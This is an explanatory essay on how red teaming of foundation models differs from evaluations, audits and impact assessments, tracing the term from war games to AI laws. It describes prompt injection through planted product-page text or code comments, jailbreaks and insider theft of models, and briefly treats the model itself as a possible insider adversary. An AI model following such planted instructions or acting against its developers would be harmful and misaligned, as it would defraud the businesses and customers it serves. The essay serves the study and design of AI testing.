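# Red teaming for foundation models: how to tell it from evaluations, audits and impact assessments

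## What red teaming, evaluation, audit and impact assessment mean

Red teaming means testing something by acting as its adversary. The term began in military war games and then moved into computer security. Companies and governments now also apply the term to much of their testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models, such as language models, on which developers build many products. Evaluation, audit and impact assessment are other ways to examine such a model or product, and people who commission or read the work often confuse the four.

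Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant on a foundation model and lets it issue refunds. A red team would play a dishonest customer and try, by any means, to get money back for goods it never returned. Evaluators would give the assistant several hundred refund requests with known right answers and count how many it decided correctly. An auditor from outside the shop would check whether the refund controls, such as spending limits and logs, meet a written standard, and would sign a conclusion that the shop's bank could rely on. The people writing an impact assessment would start before launch by asking which customers the assistant is likely to treat worse, perhaps those who write poor English, and whether the shop should launch it, change it or drop it.

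### The basic terms

In red teaming, people or programs act as an adversary, search for failures and adapt their attempts to what they find. If a red team's ninth request to the refund assistant partly succeeds, the team will base the tenth on it. A tester who only sends a fixed list of trick requests is running a test with hostile content, not red teaming, because the requests don't change in response to the results. The adversary is the person, group or system whose aims and resources the team simulates.

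A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, using a stated procedure and scoring rule. If the test items and scoring rule are fixed, the evaluation is a benchmark, and anyone can run it again on another model. Many writers use "evaluation" for all testing, including red teaming, so a request for "an evaluation" doesn't specify which kind of test the buyer wants.

An audit is an examination of whether a system or organisation meets stated criteria. The auditor must be independent of the work being examined and reach a conclusion that others can rely on. An impact assessment is a structured forecast of how a planned use of a system will affect people, and an organisation makes one to decide whether and how to go ahead.

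A threat model states who might cause harm, by what means, with what access, and to what. For the refund assistant, it might describe a customer with an ordinary account who can only type into the chat window, has an evening to spare, and wants refunds for goods they never returned. If one of these elements changes, the test must change too. For example, a team that only typed into the chat window would learn almost nothing about the risk from an employee who can edit the refund policy that the assistant consults.

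The US missile defence programme once chose the members of a red team to match a threat model, that of a poorly equipped opponent. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, a committee of independent advisers to the Pentagon, describes how the programme's managers responded to a worry that they were neglecting crude countermeasures. They brought together about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees, gave them no classified information about the defence, and asked them to design ways around it. The recruits used commercial software, standard machine tools and commercial electronics, and several of the devices they built succeeded in flight tests. An expert with a security clearance could have found cleverer countermeasures, but those would have been weaker evidence of what a poorly equipped opponent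 could do. The Board could not tell whether the missile defence programme had changed much as a result.

Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and rules meant to stop a model from causing harm, such as a $100 cap on refunds without human approval. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing the unwanted behaviour. If the judge counts 14 improper refunds in 200 attempts, the rate is 7 percent. A stress test puts a system under extreme or unusual conditions and doesn't need an adversary. For example, the shop might send the assistant all of January's returns in one hour. A scope statement is a short document, written before testing, that specifies the adversary, what is being protected, the conditions and the purpose.

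### From war games to computer networks

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game the Prussian army used in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States.

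People on the red side can form intentions the blue side did not expect. In 1962 the red players in one of the Sigma games, a series of US war games about Vietnam, said they had meant to win even if it took years, while blue's aim seemed to be not to lose. War on the Rocks recounts that this was two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident, after which the United States entered the war openly. The red team that Sandoz headed for J9901, a later US military experiment, was supposed to expose new concepts to an "adaptive enemy".

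Organisers can also take that freedom away. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US joint exercise, billed it as an experiment that would give the opposing force some free play. The Defense Science Board judged it more a demonstration than an experiment, because the organisers had orchestrated events in a way that prevented free play. Cancian (2017), in *Red Team*, a review of Micah Zenko's book of the same name, recalls that the opposing force had nonetheless beaten the blue side by simple means, including suicide boats and messages carried by runners.

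By then the term had a second, wider meaning. The Defense Science Board counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams alongside stand-in adversaries. In the Board's view, they all deliberately challenged an organisation's own plans and assumptions, though it admitted that the boundary with other management tools was "not a sharp one". *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) describes how this wider form of red teaming spread after the planning failures of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US Army founded a school in 2004 to teach planners to recognise bias and question assumptions, and closed it in 2021.

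Gerber served on the red team of US Central Command in 2012 and 2013. The team disputed the assumptions in the command's plans that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban once the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon fall. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no clear process for turning them into formal plans. The team was testing the command's reasoning, so nobody had to play the Taliban. Gerber distinguishes this work from wargaming because a plan can do well against an enemy's moves and still rest on a false belief about an ally.

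Majumdar and colleagues treat critical thinking as the original purpose of red teaming, and complain that cybersecurity and AI have reduced it to attack. Their own history doesn't fit that claim well, since it starts with red pieces representing an enemy. Cancian takes the adversary's perspective to be the usual meaning and warns readers that Zenko's definition is broader than normal. A shop buying a test of its refund assistant can also check the narrower meaning more easily, because it can ask the testers which adversary they played and what that adversary wanted.

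Computer security adopted the narrower meaning. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, was using red teams in the 1980s to assess the security of classified systems. The current official definition of *red team*, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes from a 2022 glossary for national security systems. It describes a team that has permission to imitate a likely attacker and use that attacker's methods against an organisation's defences. The team aims to improve the organisation's security by demonstrating what successful attacks do and what works for the defenders. The term is used much more loosely in AI, where the Georgetown University research centre CSET calls its usage "fuzzier" (CSET, 2025).

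### Eligible Receiver 97

A June 1997 exercise had all the parts: an adversary, defenders, rules and a report. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Staff Crisis Action Team (CAT) Activation* (1997), the order that called up the Pentagon's crisis team, labels it a "no-notice" exercise.

According to Martelle (2018), an NSA red team in *Eligible Receiver 97* played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces that wanted to pressure the US government to change its policies towards those states. The scenario included physical attacks as well as computer attacks. Participants posing as North Korean special forces hijacked a real ship at sea, and the script included hostages at satellite tracking stations. A blue team from several agencies had to recommend responses.

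*Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of briefing slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, separates the red team's real attacks from its simulated ones. The team broke into many computer systems on defence networks, changed and removed data, and interrupted email. It only simulated attacks on power and telephone systems, based on assessed vulnerabilities. The exercise therefore gave much stronger evidence about the military's networks than about the power grid, where the result depended on the planners' own estimate of what an attacker could do.

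Richard Marshall, an NSA lawyer who helped to design the exercise, told Security Magazine that he had to persuade the Attorney General, among others, that it would not break the law or bring down the internet. Apart from legal limits, the planners designed the operation as they would an attack on a real adversary. The team was limited to software already available on the internet, but it still gained full administrative control on more than 35 government networks. The exercise was so secret that the NSA's own security staff interviewed Marshall as a possible spy.

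Briefing slides released as the Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* record that, after the attacks, the NSA passed most of its list of vulnerabilities to the agency that ran the networks and expected to finish the rest by August. Specialists visited the commands that the red team had attacked, and the Joint Staff planned to test the recommended fixes in later exercises. The Joint Chiefs' findings concerned people and procedures at least as much as software. They found that the military had little ability to detect an attack, found it very hard to identify who was behind one, and made decisions too slowly to keep up.

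Eight months later, intruders broke into US military systems through a well-known flaw in a common operating system. The Joint Chiefs feared a coordinated attack linked to operations in the Gulf, but the FBI traced the intrusion to two sixteen-year-olds in California. The Joint Staff concluded that the incident confirmed the exercise's findings. Although it was assessing its own work, the same failures of warning, detection and attribution had recurred. The exercise may even have understated the danger, since Martelle quotes the red team's chief targeting officer as saying that the team played only "about 30%" of what it could have.

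The exercise's design had gaps too. An officer on the Joint Staff complained in a Joint Chiefs of Staff observation report that it gave the staff's policy planners no opportunity to coordinate with the rest of government. The exercise could therefore show little about that part of the response.

NIST's glossary also names the other roles in this kind of exercise. In NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, the blue team defends over a significant period, in a representative operational setting and under rules. A white team referees, helps set the rules of engagement and the measures of success, and is normally responsible for drawing the lessons and reporting the results.

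### Red team exercises and penetration tests

Security firms sell both penetration tests and red team exercises, which outsiders tend to confuse. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit as many weaknesses as possible in a defined computer system. In a red team exercise, the testers pursue a goal that a real attacker would have, and they test the defenders as well as the computers.

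Penetration testers and red teams both imitate attackers, so that alone does not distinguish them. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of protective measures, covers both. Its entry on penetration testing, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, describes testers duplicating adversaries' actions within set limits of time, resources and skill. The passage on red team exercises, reprinted by myctrl.tools, widens the target to an organisation's "mission and business functions" and the methods to include deceiving staff by email or telephone. Penetration testing may happen mainly in a laboratory, whereas a red team exercise should reflect real conditions.

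The Center for Internet Security (CIS) drew a similar distinction in an older edition of its security guidance. Penetration testers identify vulnerabilities and then demonstrate what an adversary could do with them, while red team exercises cover the whole range of an organisation's policies, processes and defences. According to CIS, the exercises test whether the organisation is ready to identify and stop attacks or respond quickly. To test this, red teams often work unannounced, with only a few insiders told, because defenders who know when to expect an attack will be watching for it.

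CIS also made a penetration testing programme a precondition for red team exercises, which is sensible because a stealthy attack is an expensive way to find obvious holes. To check compliance, an assessor reads the organisation's policy and asks security staff when they last held an exercise. That check is closer to an audit and involves no attack.

Penetration testers might spend two weeks on the shop's login page, payment connection and chat window, then hand over a list of thirty weaknesses in order of severity. A red team might instead get a single goal, to extract $5,000 in false refunds over a month without the fraud desk noticing. It might need only one weakness and never look for the other twenty-nine, but the shop would find out whether the fraud desk noticed, when, and what it did next. If the shop mainly wants the list of weaknesses, it should buy the penetration test.

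### Four questions

The shop would have to settle several things before either team began. The planners of Eligible Receiver did the same when they chose which states to play, which networks to attack, what to do for real and what to do with the results. Four questions cover these choices, and they also help to identify red teaming when the label on a piece of work is unreliable: who the adversary is, what the testers are trying to protect, when and where they do the work, and what the work is for.

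## How companies, researchers and laws use the term

Two papers from 2022 brought the term to language models but used it for different things. By the end of 2023, AI companies were applying it to open-ended exploration, capability tests and stress tests, and a US president had signed a definition broad enough to cover all three.

### Two papers from 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses "red teaming" to mean an automatic search for failures. The researchers, mainly at the AI company DeepMind, had one language model write questions, a chatbot based on the model Gopher answer them, and a classifier program flag the offensive answers. In the simplest version, the first model produced half a million questions by continuing a list of questions to ask someone. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 percent.

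Perez and colleagues wanted the first half million questions to be in natural language and to represent failures that ordinary users may meet. No adversary shaped these questions, and only 2.3 percent were themselves offensive. Other versions of the question writer learned from their successes. One, rewarded for every offensive reply it provoked, got such replies more than 40 percent of the time, but by then 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible". Perez and colleagues recommended the harder questions for modelling hostile users and the more varied ones for coverage. They called both approaches red teaming, but a security specialist would probably use that term for the versions that adapted and call the first half million questions a very large random test.

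Anthropic, another AI company, used people as the attackers. Its paper *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) defined red teaming as probing a model adversarially for harmful outputs, by hand or automatically, "and then updating the model to avoid such outputs". The definition therefore includes fixing faults as well as finding them. The company recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make a chatbot behave badly in open-ended conversation. After each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end rated the whole attempt from 0 to 4. The workers made 38,961 attacks, and some 50 of them were responsible for about 80 percent of the total.

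The workers' search was adaptive, because they could change course from one turn to the next. But nobody told them what kind of adversary to play, such as a bored teenager, a fraudster or a propagandist, whereas the red team in Eligible Receiver played three named states. Ganguli and colleagues also deliberately left "harmful" undefined, because they considered the concept complex and subjective, and let each worker decide what counted as harmful.

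Although the crowdworkers' search was loose, it revealed a weakness that Anthropic's earlier static evaluations had missed. Those evaluations had suggested that prompting a model to be helpful, honest and harmless was an effective safety measure, but models with that prompt were not significantly harder for the crowdworkers to break than models without it. Results like this help explain why AI companies adopted the method so quickly.

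### OpenAI's "red teamers" and the Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI acknowledged in March 2023 that it was using the term "red teaming" loosely. In the GPT-4 system card, the part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that publicly describes the model's risks and the company's safety work, OpenAI lists stress testing, boundary testing (which looks for unusual inputs at the edge of what a system can handle) and red teaming as separate activities, then informally calls them all "red teaming". It calls anyone who did this work a "red teamer", for simplicity and to match the language it had used with its outside experts. In a footnote, OpenAI associates red teaming proper with probing "our organization's capabilities and resilience to attacks". It adds that it is working towards clearer terminology, especially "to avoid false assurances".

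The term "red teaming" could give false assurance. If a supplier tells the online shop that red teamers spent a month on its refund assistant, the shop will assume that they tried to steal from it. They may instead have spent the month testing misspelled names, returns written in three languages and orders dated 1970. Those tests are worth doing, but they don't show what a thief could get.

Broad use of "red teaming" continued after the promise of clearer terms. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, for a later model, reports that the company asked red teamers to carry out "exploratory capability discovery", assess new risks and stress test safeguards as the developers improved them. Capability discovery is model evaluation, even when red teamers do it.

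The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' trade body, tried to define the term later in 2023. Its *What is Red Teaming?* acknowledges "a lack of clarity" about the term. For cybersecurity, the Forum describes a technique that "emulates realistic attacks on systems". For frontier models, it describes "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. The second description does not mention attacks. A biologist who sets a model exam questions about viruses, with no safeguards to bypass and no attacker to imitate, is identifying harmful capabilities and so fits the Forum's definition.

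The case studies supplied by four companies vary widely within the definition. Microsoft gave more than 20 of its own specialists the raw GPT-4 model and asked them to identify as many risks and failure modes as possible. Anthropic began with threat models, then spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, taught them how to get round its safeguards, and had them judge whether the model could help someone cause biological harm. The Forum calls both red teaming. Its summaries also need checking against the originals, since it says DeepMind's method found about 500,000 questions that provoked offensive replies, while Perez and colleagues report tens of thousands of such replies.

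Researchers have since tightened the Forum's wording or replaced it. *STAR* (2024), a method for red teaming language models, adopts the Forum's definition but adds that red teaming is an umbrella term for methods that probe a system adversarially. "Adversarial" here means that the tester intends to bring out undesirable behaviour. This excludes ordinary use but not most software testing, where testers also intend to bring out faults. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) ties the purpose of red teaming to an "adversarial mindset" and separates the practice from traditional evaluations of trustworthiness and bias.

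### Executive Order 14110, phrase by phrase

Later writers most often quote the definition in *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on safe and trustworthy AI. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it two days later. It defines "AI red-teaming" in two sentences, which the table below breaks into parts.

| Wording in the order | Does it imply an adversary? | What else it would admit |
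|---|---|---|
| "a structured testing effort" | No | Any planned test, including a benchmark |
| "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" | "Vulnerabilities" suggests someone who could exploit them; "flaws" does not | A check for arithmetic errors in refunds |
| "often in a controlled environment" | No | Laboratory tests and, because of "often", tests anywhere else |
| "in collaboration with developers of AI" | No; few real attackers get such help | Joint testing with the people whose work is under test |
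| "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams'" | Only through the name | Work by any other group, because of "most often" |
| "adopt adversarial methods" | Yes, as the usual case | Attack techniques with no particular attacker in mind |
| "harmful or discriminatory outputs" | No | A count of biased answers to ordinary questions |
| "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" | No | Almost any surprise |
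| "limitations" | No | A test of tasks the model cannot do |
| "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system" | Yes, since somebody has to misuse it | A desk study of misuse, with no attack |

The definition firmly requires only a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities. It mentions adversarial methods only when describing what happens "most often", and lists misuse as one example among several. The shop's test on several hundred refund requests with known right answers would arguably qualify. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* similarly describes the definition as broader than the one in security, and says it "does not necessarily require adversarial attacks".

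The order also describes red teaming in a controlled environment with cooperative developers, whereas red teams in security attack unannounced and under real conditions. The order's approach suits a search for faults in a model before release, when there may be no defenders to surprise, but it can't show whether anyone would notice an attack on a product in use.

Much of the order's wording predates it. OpenAI had taken its definition for the GPT-4 system card from a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, who described a structured effort to find "flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system. They wrote that dedicated red teams sought to adopt "an attacker's mindset and methods". The order repeats so much of this definition that its drafters probably worked from it. They dropped plans and organisations, leaving the AI system as the only target. They also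 dropped "mindset" while keeping "methods", which matters because a tester can use an attacker's method, such as running through a file of known trick requests, without asking what an attacker would want.

Readers sometimes take the definition to require adversarial methods. In February 2024 a university workshop met to help NIST with the red teaming guidelines that the order had called for. Its report, Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), paraphrases the definition as a testing effort "using adversarial methods" and omits the words "most often". This slip is natural because most people associate "red" with an opponent. However, panellists at the same workshop also asked whether red teaming had to be adversarial or could simply aim to uncover flaws.

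By then the narrow meaning of "red team", the one Pentagon planners would have used in 1997, needed its own name. In its *Response to NIST RFI* (2024), the think tank IAPS asked NIST to include "adversary simulation" in its red teaming guidelines, meaning a realistic imitation of well-resourced, persistent and highly motivated opponents.

Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025, and AGORA's database entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, marks it as defunct. The definition is still in use, and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes both sentences in full to explain the term.

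### Workshops and surveys of the field

Complaints about the word began before the order. On 12 September 2023, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held an online workshop to inform the UK government ahead of that November's AI Safety Summit. According to Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks*, the discussion among academics, companies, charities, lawyers and officials showed how loosely people across AI used the term. They write that a crucial first step would be a clear, shared taxonomy and norms for whom to involve, how to run the work and how to share findings. They describe red teaming as useful for medium-term risks and for assessing known ones, and list unknown and chronic risks among its main limitations.

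Four months later, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) at Carnegie Mellon University published *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a closer look at what the term covered. They compared six exercises from public reports, including those at Anthropic, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI and one at the hacker convention DEF CON. They found that the exercises differed in their purpose, what was tested, the setting (including the people, their resources and their methods) and the decisions that followed.

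The six exercises differed widely. Two ran for six or seven months, whereas crowdworkers and convention visitors spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. A few organisers looked for specific risks, such as those to national security, but more of them looked for anything "harmful". People with little time tended to repeat whatever kind of failure was easiest to produce. Organisers published examples of the failures in only three of the six cases. All six exercises exposed problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed the worst faults, or withholding the model may never have been an option. The public reports seldom gave enough detail to tell.

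Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by type of harm and by method. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that people broadly agree on, such as leaks of private data. People did the testing by hand in 20 papers and with help from AI in 42. In 14 papers a program modified prompts until one worked, and in 28 the researchers attacked a chosen part of the model, its training or its interface.

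Feffer and colleagues conclude from this variety that researchers have described all the approaches as red teaming. Their search weakens that conclusion, because some of the 104 papers it covered may never have used the term. They searched for "jailbreak", the popular word for getting round a model's safeguards, as well as "red-teaming", because they considered the techniques similar in spirit. They also counted papers that built benchmarks or defences. The six exercises are better evidence of how broadly the term was used, even though organisers chose what to disclose about them.

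Feffer and colleagues' paper is best known for the charge of "security theater", which usually means measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They object specifically to offering red teaming, as publicly defined, as a cure for every possible risk. They accept that companies may red team effectively in private, and they think the term may be valuable as a "big-tent idea" for many kinds of work against AI harms. They note that the executive order mentions red teaming eight times but leaves open who besides the developers should take part, with what resources, how to report the findings and whether red teaming is sufficient alone. To fill these gaps, they propose a list of questions for organisers.

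They also cite a survey of AI lab members in which 98 percent of respondents agreed that labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. Agreement may have been so high partly because each respondent could imagine a different exercise. When NIST invited comments on its task under the order, companies, academics and civil society groups all asked for a clearer definition, including firms that had already done red teaming.

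### Where practitioners draw the boundary

A clearer definition would have to settle a dispute among practitioners. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. Their 2025 study, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, written for the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, found that some practitioners set limits on what counts as red teaming while others left it open.

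People who distinguish red teaming from other assessments usually take computer security as their standard. One interviewee, given the pseudonym Will, complained that much so-called red teaming of AI was "just scanning for normal things that should have been done prior to release". Routine technical tests and a risk assessment should cover those. "Red teams are for the stuff you haven't considered," he said. This contradicts the summary of the RAND workshop, according to which red teaming handled unknown risks badly. The two accounts most likely refer to different activities. Will had in mind a team that is free to question how a whole organisation works, whereas much of the red teaming of AI in 2023 consisted of people typing prompts into a model.

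Practitioners who leave the boundary open expect the field to discover the definition by experimenting. Their view of red teaming includes the amateurs who, within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, were sharing on social media ways to defeat its safeguards. These amateurs don't meet any security standard for realistic testing, but they taught professionals a good deal about how models fail. The same person can hold both attitudes at different times. Will himself said that "the definition is being discovered", and practitioners often disagreed mainly about when to stop experimenting and settle on a definition.

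The interviewees the study quotes on definitions spoke between July and December 2023, when ChatGPT was about a year old. Their comments are better evidence of how the dispute began than of where it stands now.

#### Why the word widened

One reason was a shortage of other tests. Benchmarks are hard to write for a general-purpose model, which accepts almost any text and can produce almost any text in reply. Its developers also can't know everything in the training data and have only a rough idea of what customers will use the model for. Jasmine, an industry practitioner in the study, said the point of red teaming was "to make up for the fact that we don't have very good evaluation". People will naturally use the term for evaluations if red teaming is filling in for them. After a workshop in December 2024, CSET still judged that evaluation methods had failed to keep pace with AI.

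Machine learning also had its own meaning of "adversarial". Researchers had for years studied adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a model to make mistakes. In the classic demonstration, an image classifier labels an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers make such images to learn the worst a system can do. A specialist with that background can therefore call a search for worst cases "adversarial", and then "red teaming", without having an attacker in mind.

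People attack language models in plain language, so anyone who can use a chatbot can try to make it misbehave, whereas breaking into a defence network in 1997 took training. Organisers could therefore recruit crowdworkers, convention visitors and community groups, who brought concerns that had little to do with security. Deciding whether a reply is demeaning, for example, takes human judgement, often from the people it demeans. Singh and colleagues found that some practitioners valued red teaming because it let more of those people take part.

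The newest extension of the term follows the shift from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) changes the target of red teaming from harmful text to harmful actions, which a series of inputs may trigger across several tools and sessions. Its method includes planting something in one step and tracing how it spreads, which is an attacker's work. It also includes comparing what the agent can do with what its makers have declared, and testing its limits with a pass or fail for each. This boundary testing is one phase of the method, whereas OpenAI listed it separately from red teaming in 2023.

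#### The case for a broad term

Some serious harms can occur without an attacker, and a narrow definition of red teaming could exclude them from the exercise that gets the attention and the budget. In a public challenge called Adversarial Nibbler, participants looked for innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. A request for people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people. The person who typed it might have meant no harm, so a red team that only imitated criminals would have had no reason to try it.

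Singh and colleagues favour a permissive approach for this reason, provided that it includes critical thinking about the organisation that builds a model and the society that uses it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, also treats red teaming as one discipline within a broad field of testing and evaluation, but concedes that it "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". A broad term works well for recruiting the public, since few people would sign up for an exercise with a technical name.

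Using the term broadly causes problems when somebody has to interpret the results. Sam, who worked on safety at an AI company, disliked calling content tests red teaming because "it does cast our users as the adversary". The distinction also matters statistically. A team that hunts for failures will find them far more often than ordinary users do, so its failure rate is a poor guide to how often the product fails in normal use. If the shop's red team gets an improper refund in 14 of 200 attempts, the shop can't conclude that 7 percent of its customers will get one. When a report uses the term broadly, readers may not know whether a number describes red teamers or ordinary users.

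More precise names are available. Slides from a talk about AI red teams, published by AI Village, the group behind the DEF CON event, distinguish three kinds of work: classic red teaming of infrastructure and supply chains, machine learning red teaming, and adversarial testing of models. A buyer could request any of these by name and know roughly what to expect. For a product with a model built into it, the slides recommend combining all three.

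### Wording in current laws and standards

Laws and standards have so far been less useful to the buyer than those slides. The EU's AI Act, which European governments formally adopted in May 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through hostile testing, which it calls "adversarial testing". An annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing, but the Act defines neither term.

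People therefore describe the same provisions differently. Singh and colleagues write that the Act mandated red teaming as part of model evaluation, while the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) reports a duty to evaluate models for systemic risks. The institute's wording is safer, because a developer could satisfy the Act with another form of adversarial testing if it persuaded the EU's AI Office that this was adequate. Developers can sign the Code of Practice that accompanies the Act to help show that they comply. The Code also leaves red teaming undefined, but lists it as one of several evaluation methods, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps a human user.

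Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, defines red teaming in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* as "a type of evaluation method" that looks for weaknesses in generative AI models. In practice, Ofcom explains, this means attacking a model with a range of prompts to see whether it will generate harmful content, after which the team can work on fixes such as filters. This definition is narrower than the US order's because it explicitly involves an attack, but it still doesn't specify who the attacker is or include any target other than the model. It comes from a research programme, while the legal duty on online services is to assess the risks of the generative AI they use and take proportionate steps against them.

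The US federal government replaced the 2023 order's approach with a voluntary one. Trump signed an order on AI safety in June 2026, after Anthropic had limited the release of a model that could find and exploit software flaws. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order relies on companies' cooperation and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Under a voluntary scheme, what counts as an adequate test will depend largely on what companies and the government agree.

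California's 2025 frontier AI law does not use the term "red teaming". It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, but lets them choose which tests to use. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires a published safety plan and does not define red teaming.

The two newest technical documents concentrate on attacks. One is a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems, with a focus on agents, which NIST (2026) released on 9 November 2026 and opened for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the stage in a system's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The announcement doesn't mention red teaming, and NIST's official definition of a red team is still the one from computer security. The draft may still help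 a buyer more than another definition would, because a shop, for example, could use its categories to describe the dishonest customer or disloyal employee it is worried about.

On 20 October 2026, the security community OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, a full procedure with eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The phases from reconnaissance to persistence follow the order of a real intrusion, so anyone who uses the manual will find it hard to leave out the attacker. OWASP nonetheless presents it as guidance for "evaluating the security, safety, and robustness" of AI systems, so the broad meaning of "red teaming" still applies. The name of the sixth phase could mislead anyone who commissions such work. In an attack procedure, "impact assessment" most likely means working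 out how much damage a successful attack could do, but it is also the name of the forecast that some organisations must produce before launch.

### The argument against mandating one method

The RAND workshop's summary advises against making any specific method, including red teaming, the focus of a legal mandate. Hicks and colleagues describe red teaming as one tool for identifying and assessing risks and "not a governance mechanism in itself". In this view, if governments do impose duties, they should require a complete approach to managing risk, with red teaming used where it suits the danger. A team that spends a few weeks attacking a model, for instance, is poorly suited to studying a harm that builds up slowly over years of use. The advice summarises a day's discussion and was not based on a trial of different mandates, but the history of the term supports it. Under the 2023 definition,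 a developer required to "red team" could have run a benchmark and reasonably argued that it had complied.

Feffer and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same confusion and call for more top-down guidance and requirements. They have a point too, because a developer with a free choice of method can pick a lenient one, and a regulator can check a duty to carry out a particular test more easily than a general duty to manage risk. A regulator could require developers to manage risks in general and still require a test attack for dangers that come from attackers. That requirement would need to state whom the testers must imitate and what access they get, since none of the current definitions would supply those details.

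## First question: who is the adversary?

Testers can imitate an adversary only if someone has described it. A useful description covers the adversary's aim, skill, resources, access and persistence (how long they will keep trying). The aim matters most. NIST defines an adversary as an actor that "conducts or has the intent to conduct detrimental activities". Read literally, this could include a customer who does damage by accident. Singh and colleagues quote the definition and add that security specialists usually assume the adversary means to attack and wants a particular outcome.

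For the online shop's refund assistant, three descriptions might look like this:

| | Dishonest customer | Outside seller who plants text | Disloyal employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Refunds for goods never returned | Refusal of every return of the seller's own goods | Refunds paid to a friend |
| Skill | Has read tips on social media | Knows that the assistant reads product pages | Knows the refund policy and its gaps |
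| Resources | One account | A dozen product listings | A company login |
| Access | The chat window | The product pages | The policy file and the logs |
| Persistence | One evening | Until someone removes the listings | Years, with long pauses |

If the dishonest customer has two hundred accounts, a limit on refunds per account won't stop them, and testers with a single account would never find that out.

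### The candidates

The malicious user is the easiest adversary to play, because testers need only the access that every customer has. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* describes one challenge at DEF CON in 2023 in which visitors tried to make chatbots reveal a fake credit card number. Some malicious users want something from the product itself, while others want the model's help with a crime against a third party, in which case testers must find out whether its answers would be useful.

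An outsider can attack a model without chatting with it, by planting content that the model will read. Evolve Security's glossary entry *AI Red Teaming* gives two examples: instructions hidden in a document that an AI system will review, and malicious comments in code that an AI coding assistant will read. Gavin, a practitioner whom Singh and colleagues interviewed, traced the underlying weakness to the lack of separation between commands and data. A language model receives its instructions and the user's input in the same space, so the input can pass for an instruction. Gavin was talking about users' messages, but text planted on a seller's product page can exploit the same weakness.

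Insiders have access that customers lack, so they may need less skill. Ryan, another interviewee, wanted red teams to ask whether somebody could replace the model on its hosting platform. He also said that if a company trains a model on its confidential data, anyone who steals the model can have it write out the company's secrets. An outsider could attempt either attack, but both would be much easier for an employee with the right password.

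Some developers also treat the model itself as a possible adversary, in case it acts against their intentions. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares this situation to an insider threat.

The last candidate is the ordinary user who triggers harm by accident. Microsoft's AI red team imitates benign users, among others, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), but whether such a user counts as an adversary depends on what "adversarial" means.

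### Two senses of "adversarial"

Adversarial testers in security imitate a person with hostile intent, while those in machine learning often search for the worst a system can do, with no hostile person in mind. Singh and colleagues give the 2011 project Beat the Machine as an example of the second sense. It used a game-like interface to get people to find cases that a model got wrong. In a later worldwide contest, people used real attackers' techniques to make language models print a set boast about having been hacked, though hardly any real attacker would want that result.

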